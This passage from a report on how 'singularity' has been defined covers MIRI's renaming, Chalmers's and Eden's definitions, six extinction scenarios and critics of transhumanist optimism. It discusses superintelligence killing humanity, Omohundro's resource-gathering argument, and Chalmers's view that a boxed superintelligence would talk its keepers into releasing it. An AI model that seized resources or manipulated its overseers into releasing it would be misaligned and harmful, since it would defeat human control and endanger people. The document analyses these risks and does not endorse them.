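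Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how probable the fourth premise was. He thought it would depend on features of the machine that researchers could discover only by experimenting with early machines. He wanted them to build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and scientists' assistants, study the machines' ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology.

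He also doubted that anyone could prove a powerful machine safe. A proof would depend on our current physics, which might be wrong, and on a precise definition of "safe", which nobody had. He suspected that any machine able to think well with a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. This is a strong objection to the institute's plan but not to its fear, because the lack of a proof may be a reason not to build the machine.

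The institute's supporters also objected to the experiments, because an early machine might take off without warning and the researchers could die before they learned anything. Yudkowsky compared building AI without complete knowledge to stepping on ground that might conceal a landmine. Goertzel's plan is reasonable if early machines are weak enough to be safe and similar enough to later ones to be informative. But if an early machine is harmless only because it is weak, the experiments may falsely reassure people.

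Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010, had raised a more practical objection in 2008, in the comments on one of Yudkowsky's posts. He thought making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race and not affect the outcome. He added that researchers without a concrete design would miss important things. Yudkowsky answered that friendliness was not a module to add at the end, because doing the right thing "is the AI". He had also noticed that builders who warned him about the race had not solved even the basic problems he had found, which looked to him like "automatic killers". If Yudkowsky was right, winning the race would not have helped them. But Legg was right that other people would not wait for the institute.

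Goertzel thought delay also had victims, because advanced AI might cure diseases and greatly extend human life. He joked that people who held it back out of speculative fear were killing his grandmother. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, then, counting only people alive now, a year's delay would lead to about as many expected deaths as a 0.8% chance of extinction. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than that, so Goertzel's argument depends on the argument about probability.

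Goertzel gave no figures, but estimates of the danger can vary widely. Someone who thinks a hard takeoff is 90% likely, and that it would kill everyone in 90% of cases, should put the chance of extinction this way at 81%. Someone who puts both figures at 30% should say 9%. The second person rejects the Scary Idea, since 9% is not "highly likely", but still thinks there is a 9% chance that everyone will die. Goertzel could fairly object that "something scary is possible" does not mean that it is likely, but his own reasons were mostly reasons for being unsure, not for thinking it unlikely.

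His dispute with the institute, like the one between Ruth and Ines, was about what would happen. His values differed little from the institute's. He hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing" but wanted the old-fashioned human race to continue for anyone who preferred it. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser, 2012), his published dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, opens with a list of their points of agreement, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course.

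Goertzel named Hanson, Kurzweil and Bostrom as knowledgeable people who did not accept the Scary Idea. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made much the same argument as the four steps above, in a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" He presented doom as a serious danger to solve in advance, without claiming it was certain.

### The institute sells its name

The institute could hold these views and still use the word "singularity". In 2006 it started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with Kurzweil's help. Reason (2007) reported that about 600 people at the second one considered, among other questions, whether a superintelligence would turn the Earth and everyone on it into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treated "technological singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as two names for the same thing, a chain of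 events by which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity. They wanted to make a "controlled" explosion more likely than an "uncontrolled" one. Like Brin's "positive" and "negative", these adjectives separate good outcomes from bad ones, and the noun covers both.

In 2012 the institute asked LessWrong readers for a new name in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. According to the post, the success of Kurzweil's book had led most people to connect the singularity with accelerating change. A potential supporter had once sent the institute's summary to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves, though the summary did not mention accelerating technology. A friend in Britain avoided the word when he talked about the risks of AI because people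 he knew thought it "a bit mental".

Suggestions for a new name included the Center for AI Safety and, as a joke, the Center for Slightly Less Probable Extinction. One reader said that a prestigious academic had dismissed the institute because of its name. Another suspected that such an academic would have dismissed it anyway, since many of its other claims sounded even stranger. One argument for keeping the name was that it attracted people who were interested in Kurzweil's singularity and already comfortable with odd ideas about the far future.

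Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, had meanwhile made the confusion worse. It taught executives and entrepreneurs about new technology, and its corporate partners included Google, Cisco and GE. In December 2012 it announced that it had bought the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org (Singularity University, 2012). The university's stated mission was to help leaders use "exponentially advancing technologies" to solve humanity's problems. In the same announcement, Muehlhauser said the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), most of the proceeds would go into a fund for a "Friendly AI team".

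In *The Singularity Wars*, Joshua Fox (2013) pointed out that even Kurzweil's singularity had little to do with what the university taught. Yudkowsky called it "technoyay". Muehlhauser answered that helping people contribute to accelerating change did fit Kurzweil's meaning. Fox had also heard graduates say they were "at Singularity last week", as someone might say they were at Harvard. He thought it was time to stop using the word "singularity".

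On January 30, 2013, the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to the change as part of the sale, to prevent confusion with the university. Researchers had also said they would feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and the new name suited a shift toward technical research. Its mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

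These reasons are about reputation, not about whether a singularity can include extinction. The institute had begun to fear extinction a decade earlier and had described that fear under its old name ever since. So the renaming is poor evidence that people who expected machines to kill everyone thought "singularity" was the wrong word for that outcome.

Others made similar changes. Muehlhauser's online book, which the Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser* lists as *Facing the Singularity*, became *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. A later edition of Yudkowsky's autobiographical posts describes him worrying in 2000 about "my intelligence explosion project" and about who was paying for MIRI, which did not take that name until 2013. The edition still uses the old word where he wonders whether someone will invent lie detectors "before the Singularity".

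Bostrom had tried to clarify the word "singularity" in 1998, but by 2014 he had given up on it. He explained in *Superintelligence* that people had used it confusedly in many different senses, and that it had gathered an almost religious air of technological utopia. Most of these meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he preferred to write about the intelligence explosion and superintelligence.

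Naam objected to the term for two reasons. One was that a machine twice as intelligent as a person would not become infinitely intelligent, though Vinge never claimed that it would. His better reason was that people used the word as an answer to everything, including worries about health, the climate and poverty. Sandberg had made much the same complaint in 1998. Dvorsky, who had begun the debate by defending the Singularity, agreed that it was time to retire the term and proposed "machine intelligence explosion" as one replacement.

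### What the new vocabulary gained and lost

By dropping the word "singularity", these writers had applied Chalmers's test for verbal disputes, though not quite deliberately, and they still had plenty to disagree about. Goertzel and Yudkowsky could argue about hard takeoffs without first deciding whether they meant Kurzweil's curves. Tom could no longer object to Ruth's prediction by saying that a fatal singularity isn't a singularity, because nobody thinks an intelligence explosion has to be good for people.

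But "intelligence explosion" covers less than "singularity" did. It refers to a feedback loop, so it leaves out Vinge's prediction horizon and may leave out a slow transfer of power to machines, as in case 3. A reader who thought the explosion was the only danger might feel safe on learning that AI was improving gradually. The name "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" is even less informative. Fox liked it but pointed out that it would suit any AI laboratory, including one rushing to build the machines MIRI feared.

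The sale also meant that the best-known user of the name was an organization that wanted to encourage new technology. People who feared extinction increasingly wrote about "AI risk" or "superintelligence", so a newcomer who looked up "singularity" was more likely to find hopeful accounts of it. That may be one reason some people now assume the word implies a good outcome, though Kurzweil's readers probably assumed so already.

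The public kept using the word "singularity" for a while after the specialists dropped it. On the day MIRI announced its new name, the *New York Times* carried an article by the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price on the dangers of a possible "singularity". Dechter (2013), who was trying to build AI himself, disputed Price's forecast in *Is AI scary?* and wrote that he was not remotely worried. He too used the word "singularity", and described the idea as machines designing ever more intelligent machines.

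## 2007 to 2012: The main definitions tested against cases in which humans die

Between 2007 and 2012, before specialists abandoned the word "singularity", several of them published definitions of it. Under most of these definitions, a superintelligence that kills everyone counts as a singularity with a bad outcome. A disaster that kills everyone before any superintelligence exists does not count as a singularity, and it usually prevents one.

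### Three schools and nine meanings

In September 2007, Yudkowsky complained that people kept mashing different ideas into "Singularity paste". In a post for the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he separated three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim:

- **Accelerating change**, which he associated with Kurzweil. The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.
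- **The event horizon**, Vinge's idea. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which will make the future different in kind from the present. The strong claim is that nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as intelligent, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable.
- **The intelligence explosion**, the idea of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours would be better at making minds smarter still. The strong claim is that this would work like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and would produce superintelligence before it reached any physical limit.

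The chain reaction requires that k, the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to, be greater than 1. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 others, then 0.81, and so on. The total, counting the first, is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and then the process stops. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements, and the rounds keep growing until they reach a physical limit. A small difference in k can therefore decide whether there is an explosion, but it has no bearing on whether the resulting minds leave any humans alive.

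Yudkowsky thought that the core claims supported one another but that the strong claims tended to conflict. For example, somebody might extend today's trend in computer chips to 2099, long after smarter-than-human AI has arrived. No such forecast is possible if the event horizon is absolute, and progress will be much faster than the trend if there is an intelligence explosion.

Each of these claims could be true whether or not people survive. By 2007 Yudkowsky had feared for nearly five years that a badly designed superintelligence would kill everyone, so he had good reason to mention survival if he thought the word "singularity" required it. He did list a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", but this was his name for the dismissive idea that some "crazy nerds" have made a religion out of an unspecified huge event. According to LessWrong's reference entry on the Singularity, which repeats his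 three schools, the site mainly uses the word for the intelligence explosion.

Sandberg, by then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected nine meanings of "singularity" from the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010). Six are accelerating change, self-improving technology, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, the prediction horizon, and the inflection point at which growth begins to slow. A seventh, infinite progress in a finite time, has few if any believers. The other two are less familiar.

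In a "phase transition", the world shifts to a new form of organization, and one of Sandberg's examples is humanity "being succeeded by posthuman or artificial intelligences". Of the meanings on his list, this one comes closest to including human extinction. It doesn't require anyone to die, though, because he also considers people becoming parts of a superorganism, somewhat as single cells once became parts of animals. In a "complexity disaster", a society becomes more interconnected, which brings growing benefits but makes it less stable, until a crisis changes how it works. Such a crisis could kill many people without involving intelligent machines.

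Sandberg also shows that machines could surpass people without any acceleration. In his "linear takeover", human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows by the same amount every year. If people stay at 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 5 points a year, the machines catch up after 18 years and reach 200 after 38. Sandberg suggests that people are bad at noticing differences in intelligence far below their own level, so this steady improvement might look like a sudden jump.

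### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

Chalmers found three senses of the word in use. In the loose sense, a singularity is ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. He chose a moderate sense, which he considered the core one. In this sense, a singularity is an intelligence explosion through Good's feedback loop, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

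His three premises, described at the start of this report, lead from human-level AI to AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, and then to superintelligence. He gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster.

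Chalmers argues that human-level AI would lead to AI+ if people built it by a method they could extend, and that they will probably use such a method. Ordinary reproduction can't be extended this way, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and they could give a learning system a better algorithm or more training.

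The last step uses mathematical induction. If each generation of machines can build another that is more intelligent by at least a fixed proportion, enough generations will reach any level of intelligence. With a gain of 10% each time, machines that started at the human level would be 100 times as intelligent as people within 49 generations. But Chalmers admits that returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10% led to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even infinitely many generations would then add only about 21% in total.

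The step therefore depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Turing differed fairly little from an average person, yet Turing designed the computer and the average person designed nothing important. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's reply, this evidence is local, while the argument needs the thesis to hold globally. The objection is fair, because one comparison between two humans can't show what will happen forty generations beyond them.

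Chalmers's defeaters apply where intelligent systems have the capacity to create a superintelligence but don't use it, whereas diminishing returns would mean that they lacked the capacity. Some defeaters are situational, such as disasters and shortages of resources. Others are motivational, meaning that nobody wants to build the next system or somebody prevents it. Chalmers thought the motivational ones were most likely. But when he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then get there first. He was also careful not to count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial.

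The disasters he has in mind include a global war and gray goo, and he adds that artificial systems might also cause such a disaster. There is no singularity in his sense if AI kills everyone and ends technological progress before a superintelligence exists. If a superintelligence kills everyone, the singularity has already happened and extinction is one of its results.

Human extinction is not always a defeater, however, because Chalmers counts both machines and people among the systems that can create others. If a machine slightly more intelligent than any person killed everyone and then kept improving itself until it was superintelligent, the feedback loop would not be interrupted. The singularity would still take place, although Tom would be right that we had died before reaching it.

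In a footnote, Chalmers imagines a "singularity bomb", an AI+ designed to destroy the planet or a particular population and, failing that, to create ever more intelligent systems with the same values until one succeeds. A singularity occurs if the destruction takes a superintelligence, but not if the original machine can do it alone. The designer's intentions and the number of dead might be the same in both cases.

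Chalmers sees four options for people in a world that contains AI+ or superintelligence: extinction, isolation from the machines, living among them as inferiors, or integration, in which we become superintelligent ourselves. He prefers integration, and calls extinction obviously undesirable from a self-interested standpoint. Since he lists extinction as an option, he must not think that a singularity guarantees our survival. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks that a machine's indifference would be enough to cause extinction. He would not expect humans to survive in the long run if a machine valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence.

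### Acceleration and discontinuity

Chalmers's definition leaves out rapid change that doesn't involve Good's loop. Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, wanted a definition broad enough for a book of essays by people who disagreed. They had asked economists, computer scientists, biologists, philosophers and others to explain what the hypothesis claimed and how it could be refuted. They counted an essay as being about a technological singularity if it involved both acceleration, meaning that some quantity grows faster and faster, and discontinuity, meaning a turning point in human history. The turning point could take a few hours or years. Thorstad later adopted this account in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he also requires anyone who proposes a singularity hypothesis to specify which quantity is growing.

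Taken literally, the two conditions are too broad, because they don't require anything more intelligent than a human. Suppose that biotechnology improves faster and faster until somebody uses it to make the virus in case 5. Technology has accelerated, and the death of everyone is about as sharp a turning point as human history could have, so case 5 would be a singularity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, ruled out such cases by adding superintelligence as a third condition. He explained that the earlier definition had left it out because he and his co-authors took it to be implied.

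Eden also argued that the word is ambiguous. It may mean that artificial superintelligence emerges, which people often expect to be terrible, or that people enhance themselves into posthuman superintelligence, which usually sounds utopian. He was right that writers and critics confuse the two. But the distinction is about who becomes superintelligent, which doesn't determine whether anyone is killed. The superintelligence in case 6 is artificial and friendly, and Vinge feared that enhanced people might be worse than machines.

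### The six cases compared

These definitions give four criteria for testing the six cases from the start of the report: whether superhuman minds exist, whether an intelligence explosion occurs, whether change keeps accelerating, and whether the world crosses a prediction horizon.

An intelligence explosion and continued acceleration should be considered separately. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) define AI progress as accelerating when each advance comes more quickly than the last, and they point out that an intelligence explosion could happen without this. If AI took over the research from people, progress might jump from one advance a year to ten a year and then stay at ten.

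Testing the definitions also requires some assumptions about the cases. The superintelligences in cases 2 and 6 came from Good's feedback loop. In case 3, AI improves steadily, as in Sandberg's linear takeover, until it far surpasses people. In case 4, the posthumans are much more intelligent than anyone alive today.

| Case | Superhuman minds exist | Intelligence explosion occurs | Change keeps accelerating | Prediction horizon crossed |
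|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines no smarter than people win a war and kill everyone | No | No | Disputed | No |
| 2. A superintelligence kills everyone as a by-product | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| 3. People hand over control and die out | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
| 4. People merge with machines or upload | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| 5. People use AI to make a virus that kills everyone | No | No | No | No |
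| 6. A superintelligence exists and people thrive | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

Acceleration is disputed in case 1 because it depends on whether the victorious machines would go on inventing things. In the economist Michael Kremer's growth model, which Sandberg reviews, the growth rate of technology A is B × L × A, where L is the number of people and B is a constant. More people have more ideas, and they build on the technology that already exists. If machines count toward L, a growing population of them could keep progress accelerating without any of them being smarter than a human. If they gave up research, progress would stop. In case 5 there are no people and no machines that could replace them, so L is zero and technology stops growing.

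In cases 2 and 6, progress accelerates during the explosion but has to slow down as it approaches physical limits. The squiggle maximizer might stop doing research even sooner, once it had found the best way to make squiggles, and the people in case 6 might ask their machine to slow down. So these cases pass as long as the definition doesn't require change to accelerate forever.

Case 4 also may or may not include an intelligence explosion. Chalmers points out that emulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent, and that enhanced brains with a biological core may run into limits on their speed and structure. People could therefore become much more intelligent without an explosion, which would happen only if they repeatedly used their new intelligence to increase it further.

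Whether the prediction horizon definition fits is disputed in every case with superhuman minds, for the same reason. Minds greater than ours shape events, which fits Vinge's idea. But each case also includes people's final fate, and if somebody could have known that in advance, some of what lies beyond the horizon was predictable.

Cases 2 and 6 have the same answer in every column, although everyone dies in one and thrives in the other. Therefore, none of the four criteria distinguishes a deadly superintelligence from a friendly one.

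The war in case 1 most resembles the robot revolt in films, which Eden thinks has become the popular meaning of "singularity". But it does not meet Eden's own definition, because there is no superintelligence, or Chalmers's, because there is no intelligence explosion. It does fit Sandberg's phase transition, since artificial intelligences could replace humanity without being any smarter. The case is harder if the machines think no better than people but a thousand times as fast. Vinge would call such machines weakly superhuman, but Chalmers would not count them as more intelligent, because he assumes that speed alone does not add intelligence.

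In case 2, superintelligence and an explosion both come before the deaths, so the case satisfies Chalmers's definition. It also satisfies Eden's if the acceleration doesn't have to last forever. A definition that requires people themselves to become something greater would exclude it, and Kurzweil's definition is unclear about it, as described above. If human engineers had instead built the same machine by steady improvement, a superintelligence would still have emerged, which is one of Sandberg's nine meanings. But there would be no singularity in Chalmers's sense, because there would be no feedback loop, whether or not people died.

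### Whether anyone can foresee the outcome

If nothing beyond Vinge's horizon can be predicted, neither optimists nor pessimists should be confident. Yudkowsky illustrated this strong claim of the event horizon school with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. In his example, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. By the same reasoning, nobody could know whether a superintelligence would cure every disease or kill people to use their bodies as raw material.

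Complete ignorance would not make the chance of extinction 50%, either. Someone who treats "everyone dies" and "somebody survives" as equally likely will say 50%, while someone who treats Chalmers's four options as equally likely will say 25%. Both numbers come from how each person divided up the possibilities, not from any knowledge of machines. Someone who thought the future was absolutely unpredictable could give no figure, and would face Bostrom's objection that there was then no point in trying to improve it.

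The natural reply is that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A beginner playing against Deep Blue could not guess its next move but could be almost certain of losing. Chalmers reasons this way about locking a superintelligence inside a simulated world. He can't list everything it might do to persuade its keepers to let it out, but he concludes that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". He cites experiments by Yudkowsky in which one person played the AI and tried to talk another into releasing it.

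The beginner knows that Deep Blue plays much better chess and that its programmers built it to win. Its skill alone would not predict the result, because a strong player who is trying to lose can usually do so. Chalmers's prediction is also conditional on the machine's goals. A forecast about humanity therefore needs a claim about the machine's goals as well as its power.

Chalmers thinks that superintelligent systems that shared our values could presumably make the world fit those values, whatever methods they used. If a machine were indifferent to us, he expects that humans would go extinct in the long run. If it valued human existence only as one kind of conscious or intelligent life, he thinks our chances of survival would be "at best unclear".

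Pessimists can support their claim about goals with Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources. Optimists can try to show that engineers will be able to give a machine the goals they intend. They might also hope that Immanuel Kant was right to connect rationality with morality. If he was, Chalmers writes, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion." Chalmers leans toward David Hume's view that a mind can have any values, however rational it is. People can examine each of these claims today without being able to predict what a superintelligence would do.

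But chess makes forecasting look easier than it is, because everyone knows before a game starts that it can end only in a win, a loss or a draw. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a superintelligence could reach its goal, and some of them might leave people alive for reasons nobody has thought of. This is a good reason to be less certain that humans would die, but not a reason to expect them to survive, because people may also have overlooked some of the ways a superintelligence could kill them.

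### Whether the word should cover fatal cases

One reason to count fatal cases as singularities is that they can have the same cause as the good ones. We call an operation surgery whether or not the patient survives, because the word describes what the surgeon does. If one word covers what cases 2 and 6 have in common, people can ask, as Chalmers does, how often it would end well and how to improve the odds.

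A definition that requires a good outcome also makes the event hard to date. Suppose an intelligence explosion takes place in 2045, and the resulting superintelligence treats people well for fifteen years, then kills them all in 2060. Chalmers's definition dates the singularity to 2045. If the word implied that people flourish permanently, nobody living in 2050 could know whether a singularity had happened. If fifteen good years were enough, the event would count as a singularity even though the superintelligence later killed everyone.

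The best argument for excluding case 2 comes from Eden's posthuman scenario. Many transhumanists have used "singularity" for a change in which people become superintelligent. In case 2 nobody does, so it isn't a singularity in that sense. This definition doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good, but it also excludes case 6, where people stay biological and a separate machine makes them healthy and rich. Someone who excludes case 2 for this reason but counts case 6 as a singularity must be relying on something else, probably that case 6 is good.

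Another argument against calling human extinction a singularity is that a break in history seems to require something after it, while extinction would end history. Ulam's remark that human affairs "as we know them" could not continue does suggest that they would go on in some other form. But in case 2 machines might continue history, and human affairs as we know them would certainly have stopped. The argument shows that "singularity" would be an odd word for the virus in case 5, after which nothing much happens, but it is less convincing about a superintelligence that goes on to rebuild the galaxy.

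The word "singularity" can be useful even if it covers both the best and the worst future, just as people use "election" and "birth" whatever the outcome. Eden blames the ambiguity for "endless confusion", and someone could argue that it makes the word too confusing to be useful, but adjectives such as Brin's "positive" and "negative" solve most of this problem.

The singularity therefore includes cases in which humans die if the word means the arrival of superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, as it does for Vinge and Chalmers. Someone who uses it to mean the transformation of people into posthumans can fairly exclude case 2, but has to say so, and can't then cite forecasts of machine intelligence as evidence that the singularity is coming.

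### What people still disagree about

Banning the word ends the argument between Ruth and Tom, but other disputes about the singularity involve more than the word. Suppose one of Kurzweil's readers says the singularity will make us immortal, and a pessimist answers that it will kill us. Without the word, they can still find several disagreements that would help settle the argument, as *Verbal Disputes* recommends. They may both expect a superintelligence but disagree about whether we will have merged with machines by the time it arrives, or whether its goals will protect us if we haven't.

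They may also disagree, as Ruth and Hugo do, about how bad it would be for machines to replace humanity. Chalmers thinks this would plausibly be bad from our own point of view, but that there is a case for calling it objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity.

In case 4, people may disagree about whether anyone has died. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that included a similar case, teletransportation, in which a person is rebuilt elsewhere out of new matter. 38% accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and 31% that the person dies. If the person does die, and the same is true of uploading, then people die in case 4 too.

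Whether uploading kills someone might also be partly a verbal dispute. On what Chalmers calls the further-fact view, you could know everything about someone's body, memories and thoughts before and after uploading and still not know whether it was the same person. On the deflationary view, there would be nothing more to find out. Two people who knew all those facts and still argued about whether anyone had "died" would be arguing about a word, though they might also feel differently about being uploaded. Chalmers is not sure which view is right, but he thinks replacing the brain gradually would be the safest method on either.

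*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz 2020) explains that the obvious response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. People still argue over the word "singularity", however. Chalmers allows that what we ought to count as falling under a term is sometimes a serious practical question. For example, if a donor left money to "bring about the singularity", the trustees would need to know whether building the squiggle maximizer would qualify.

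The American philosopher Charles Stevenson suggested another reason in 1938, in an article on what he called persuasive definitions. Many words both describe things and express feelings about them. A persuasive definition changes what the word describes but keeps the feelings, so that listeners transfer them to something new. Stevenson imagined a community that admires "cultured" people, meaning those who are widely read and know the arts. A speaker then says that true culture is imaginative sensitivity, hoping that his listeners will admire that instead. The words "true" and "real" are often signs of a persuasive definition.

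The word "singularity" evokes strong feelings, including some of the awe people feel about black holes. If someone defines the true singularity as the moment humanity transcends its biology, that awe becomes attached to human enhancement, and extinction starts to look like a failure to reach the singularity rather than a risk of pursuing it. Insisting that the singularity is really just a robot revolt invites the ridicule people feel for bad films. Pessimists can use loaded definitions too. If "singularity" simply means the end of humanity, everyone who hopes for one sounds as if they want people to die.

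A definition is not wrong just because somebody has a motive for proposing it. Chalmers wanted academics to take the singularity seriously, and a careful definition helped, but he said at the start how he would use the word and argued separately that the event might happen. A definition becomes a problem when it replaces an argument, as when someone says that the singularity can't kill us because anything that killed us wouldn't be the singularity. That limits what we call a singularity, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence can't kill us.

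## 2000 to 2026: Critics of transhumanist optimism and the replies to them

Critics of transhumanist optimism have said that the singularity is religious salvation in technical terms, that wishful thinking leads its supporters to misjudge its dangers, and that the future they hope for has no place for human beings. The first two charges are reasons to doubt the forecasts, but someone could accept every forecast and still make the third. Many critics make several of these charges at once, so readers can easily mistake an argument that the singularity won't come for an argument that it would be bad.

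### Salvation in technical terms

In *One Half a Manifesto*, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) accused many of his friends and colleagues of holding a creed he called "cybernetic totalism". He thought they believed that people are only patterns of information, that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant, and that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity. Their most dramatic belief was that computers would soon, perhaps around 2020, become the masters of matter and life, after which being human would be either impossible or very different from anything we can now know. Lanier called this an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world. He complained that, like some of the worst ideologies of the past, it treated history as predestined.

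He thought the creed did harm even if its prediction was false, because people who believe in intelligent machines put up with bad software. He gave the example of Americans who borrow money they don't need because a simple credit-rating program rewards them for it. In his view, they make themselves stupid so that the program will seem smart. He called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", because people then stop taking responsibility for what they build.

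Lanier also doubted that the prophecy would come true, and asked readers to judge that argument separately. Computer chips were getting exponentially better, but software was not. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files, while his far more powerful new one had to run overnight. One reason is that the work often grows faster than the amount of data. A program that compares every file with every other makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 files and about 2 million for 2,000. Large programs are also brittle, so a small incompatibility can stop them from working, and Lanier joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from the superintelligent robots.

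In 2000, Lanier saw no sign that people could write an intelligent program, and he didn't expect one to evolve by itself. That doubt was reasonable then, but it is much weaker now. Engineers have since trained large neural networks on data, and these networks improve with more computing power and can write working software. Lanier's complaint about predestination doesn't depend on any of this, so even someone who expects superintelligence next year could share it.

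Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in much more detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writers who felt alienated from a corrupt world. Those writers expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, which the faithful would enter in purified bodies. In the modern version, people need to escape from biology because flesh decays and brains are slow and forgetful. The perfect world belongs to machine minds, and people enter it by uploading their own. Evolution and accelerating technology guarantee the change, as God did in the older version. Geraci wanted to explain the appeal of the forecasts, not to show that they were false, and he thought they helped researchers win prestige and money.

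The joke that the singularity is the "rapture of the nerds" makes the same comparison. In the Rapture, as some evangelical Christians understand it, Christ lifts the faithful up to heaven and leaves everyone else to suffer on Earth. People usually trace the joke to Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), in which a character speaks of "the Rapture for nerds". The posthumans in that novel threaten the ordinary people they left behind, so the joke didn't originally imply a happy ending.

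A resemblance to religion doesn't show that a forecast is false. A nuclear war would bring fire from the sky and the ruin of cities, much as the Book of Revelation describes, but the missiles are real. The comparison can, however, weaken one kind of evidence. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a singularity is coming, and then learn that many clever engineers expect one. If there is a 60% chance that they would expect it when it was coming, and a 20% chance that they would expect it when it wasn't, Bayes' theorem raises your estimate to

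(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 43%.

But if a wish for salvation gives the engineers a 60% chance of expecting it whether or not it will happen, your estimate should stay at 20%. That is a reason to ignore their confidence, but not their arguments. For example, Geraci's comparison gives no reason to reject any of Chalmers's three premises.

The comparison also fits predictions of doom. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* likens the fear of superintelligent AI to the coming of Gog and Magog, which in Jewish thought is a terrible trial that leads to messianic redemption. Lanier himself wrote of "cyber-armageddonists" and treated Joy's fear of self-copying machines as a version of the same belief. If the resemblance were enough to refute Kurzweil's hopes, it would also refute Joy's fears, and we could conclude that machines won't kill us without any evidence about machines.

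The charge that singularity predictions resemble religion fits some pessimists better than others. In scripture the faithful are saved in the end, but the squiggle maximizer of case 2 kills everyone, so that prediction is less like a religious apocalypse than Kurzweil's is. A pessimist who adds that people will reach paradise if they build the machine correctly is closer to the religious pattern. The charge is most damaging to writers who call the singularity inevitable or give it a date. Chalmers lists things that might prevent the singularity he forecasts, and prophecies rarely include such a list.

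### Whether hope distorts judgement

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the sociologist James Hughes, himself a leading transhumanist, argued that millennialism, the expectation that a transformed world will soon replace the present one, can distort people's judgement of risk. He thought it could make them too confident that the outcome will be wonderful or that it will be terrible. It could also make them misjudge their own influence, so that some decide nothing anyone does will matter and others decide everything depends on their own small group.

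Hughes found these biases both in people who expect a technological paradise and in those who expect an apocalypse. Someone certain that the singularity will be good has no reason to pay for safety research, and neither does someone certain that it will be fatal. People who think that only they can save the world may take risks that nobody else would accept. The young Yudkowsky, who wanted to start programming a superintelligence as soon as he had the money, might be an example. Hughes wanted people to watch for these biases without giving up hope, since millennial hopes have also inspired useful reforms.

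Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, proposed a more specific, testable effect of hope. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, he described a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes had looked for people who had publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds to computers, and found that each predicted date matched the year the predictor would turn 70. They all expected the technology to arrive just in time to save them from death. But Maes didn't write up the talk or keep her data, and Kelly quoted an account by her colleague Rodney Brooks.

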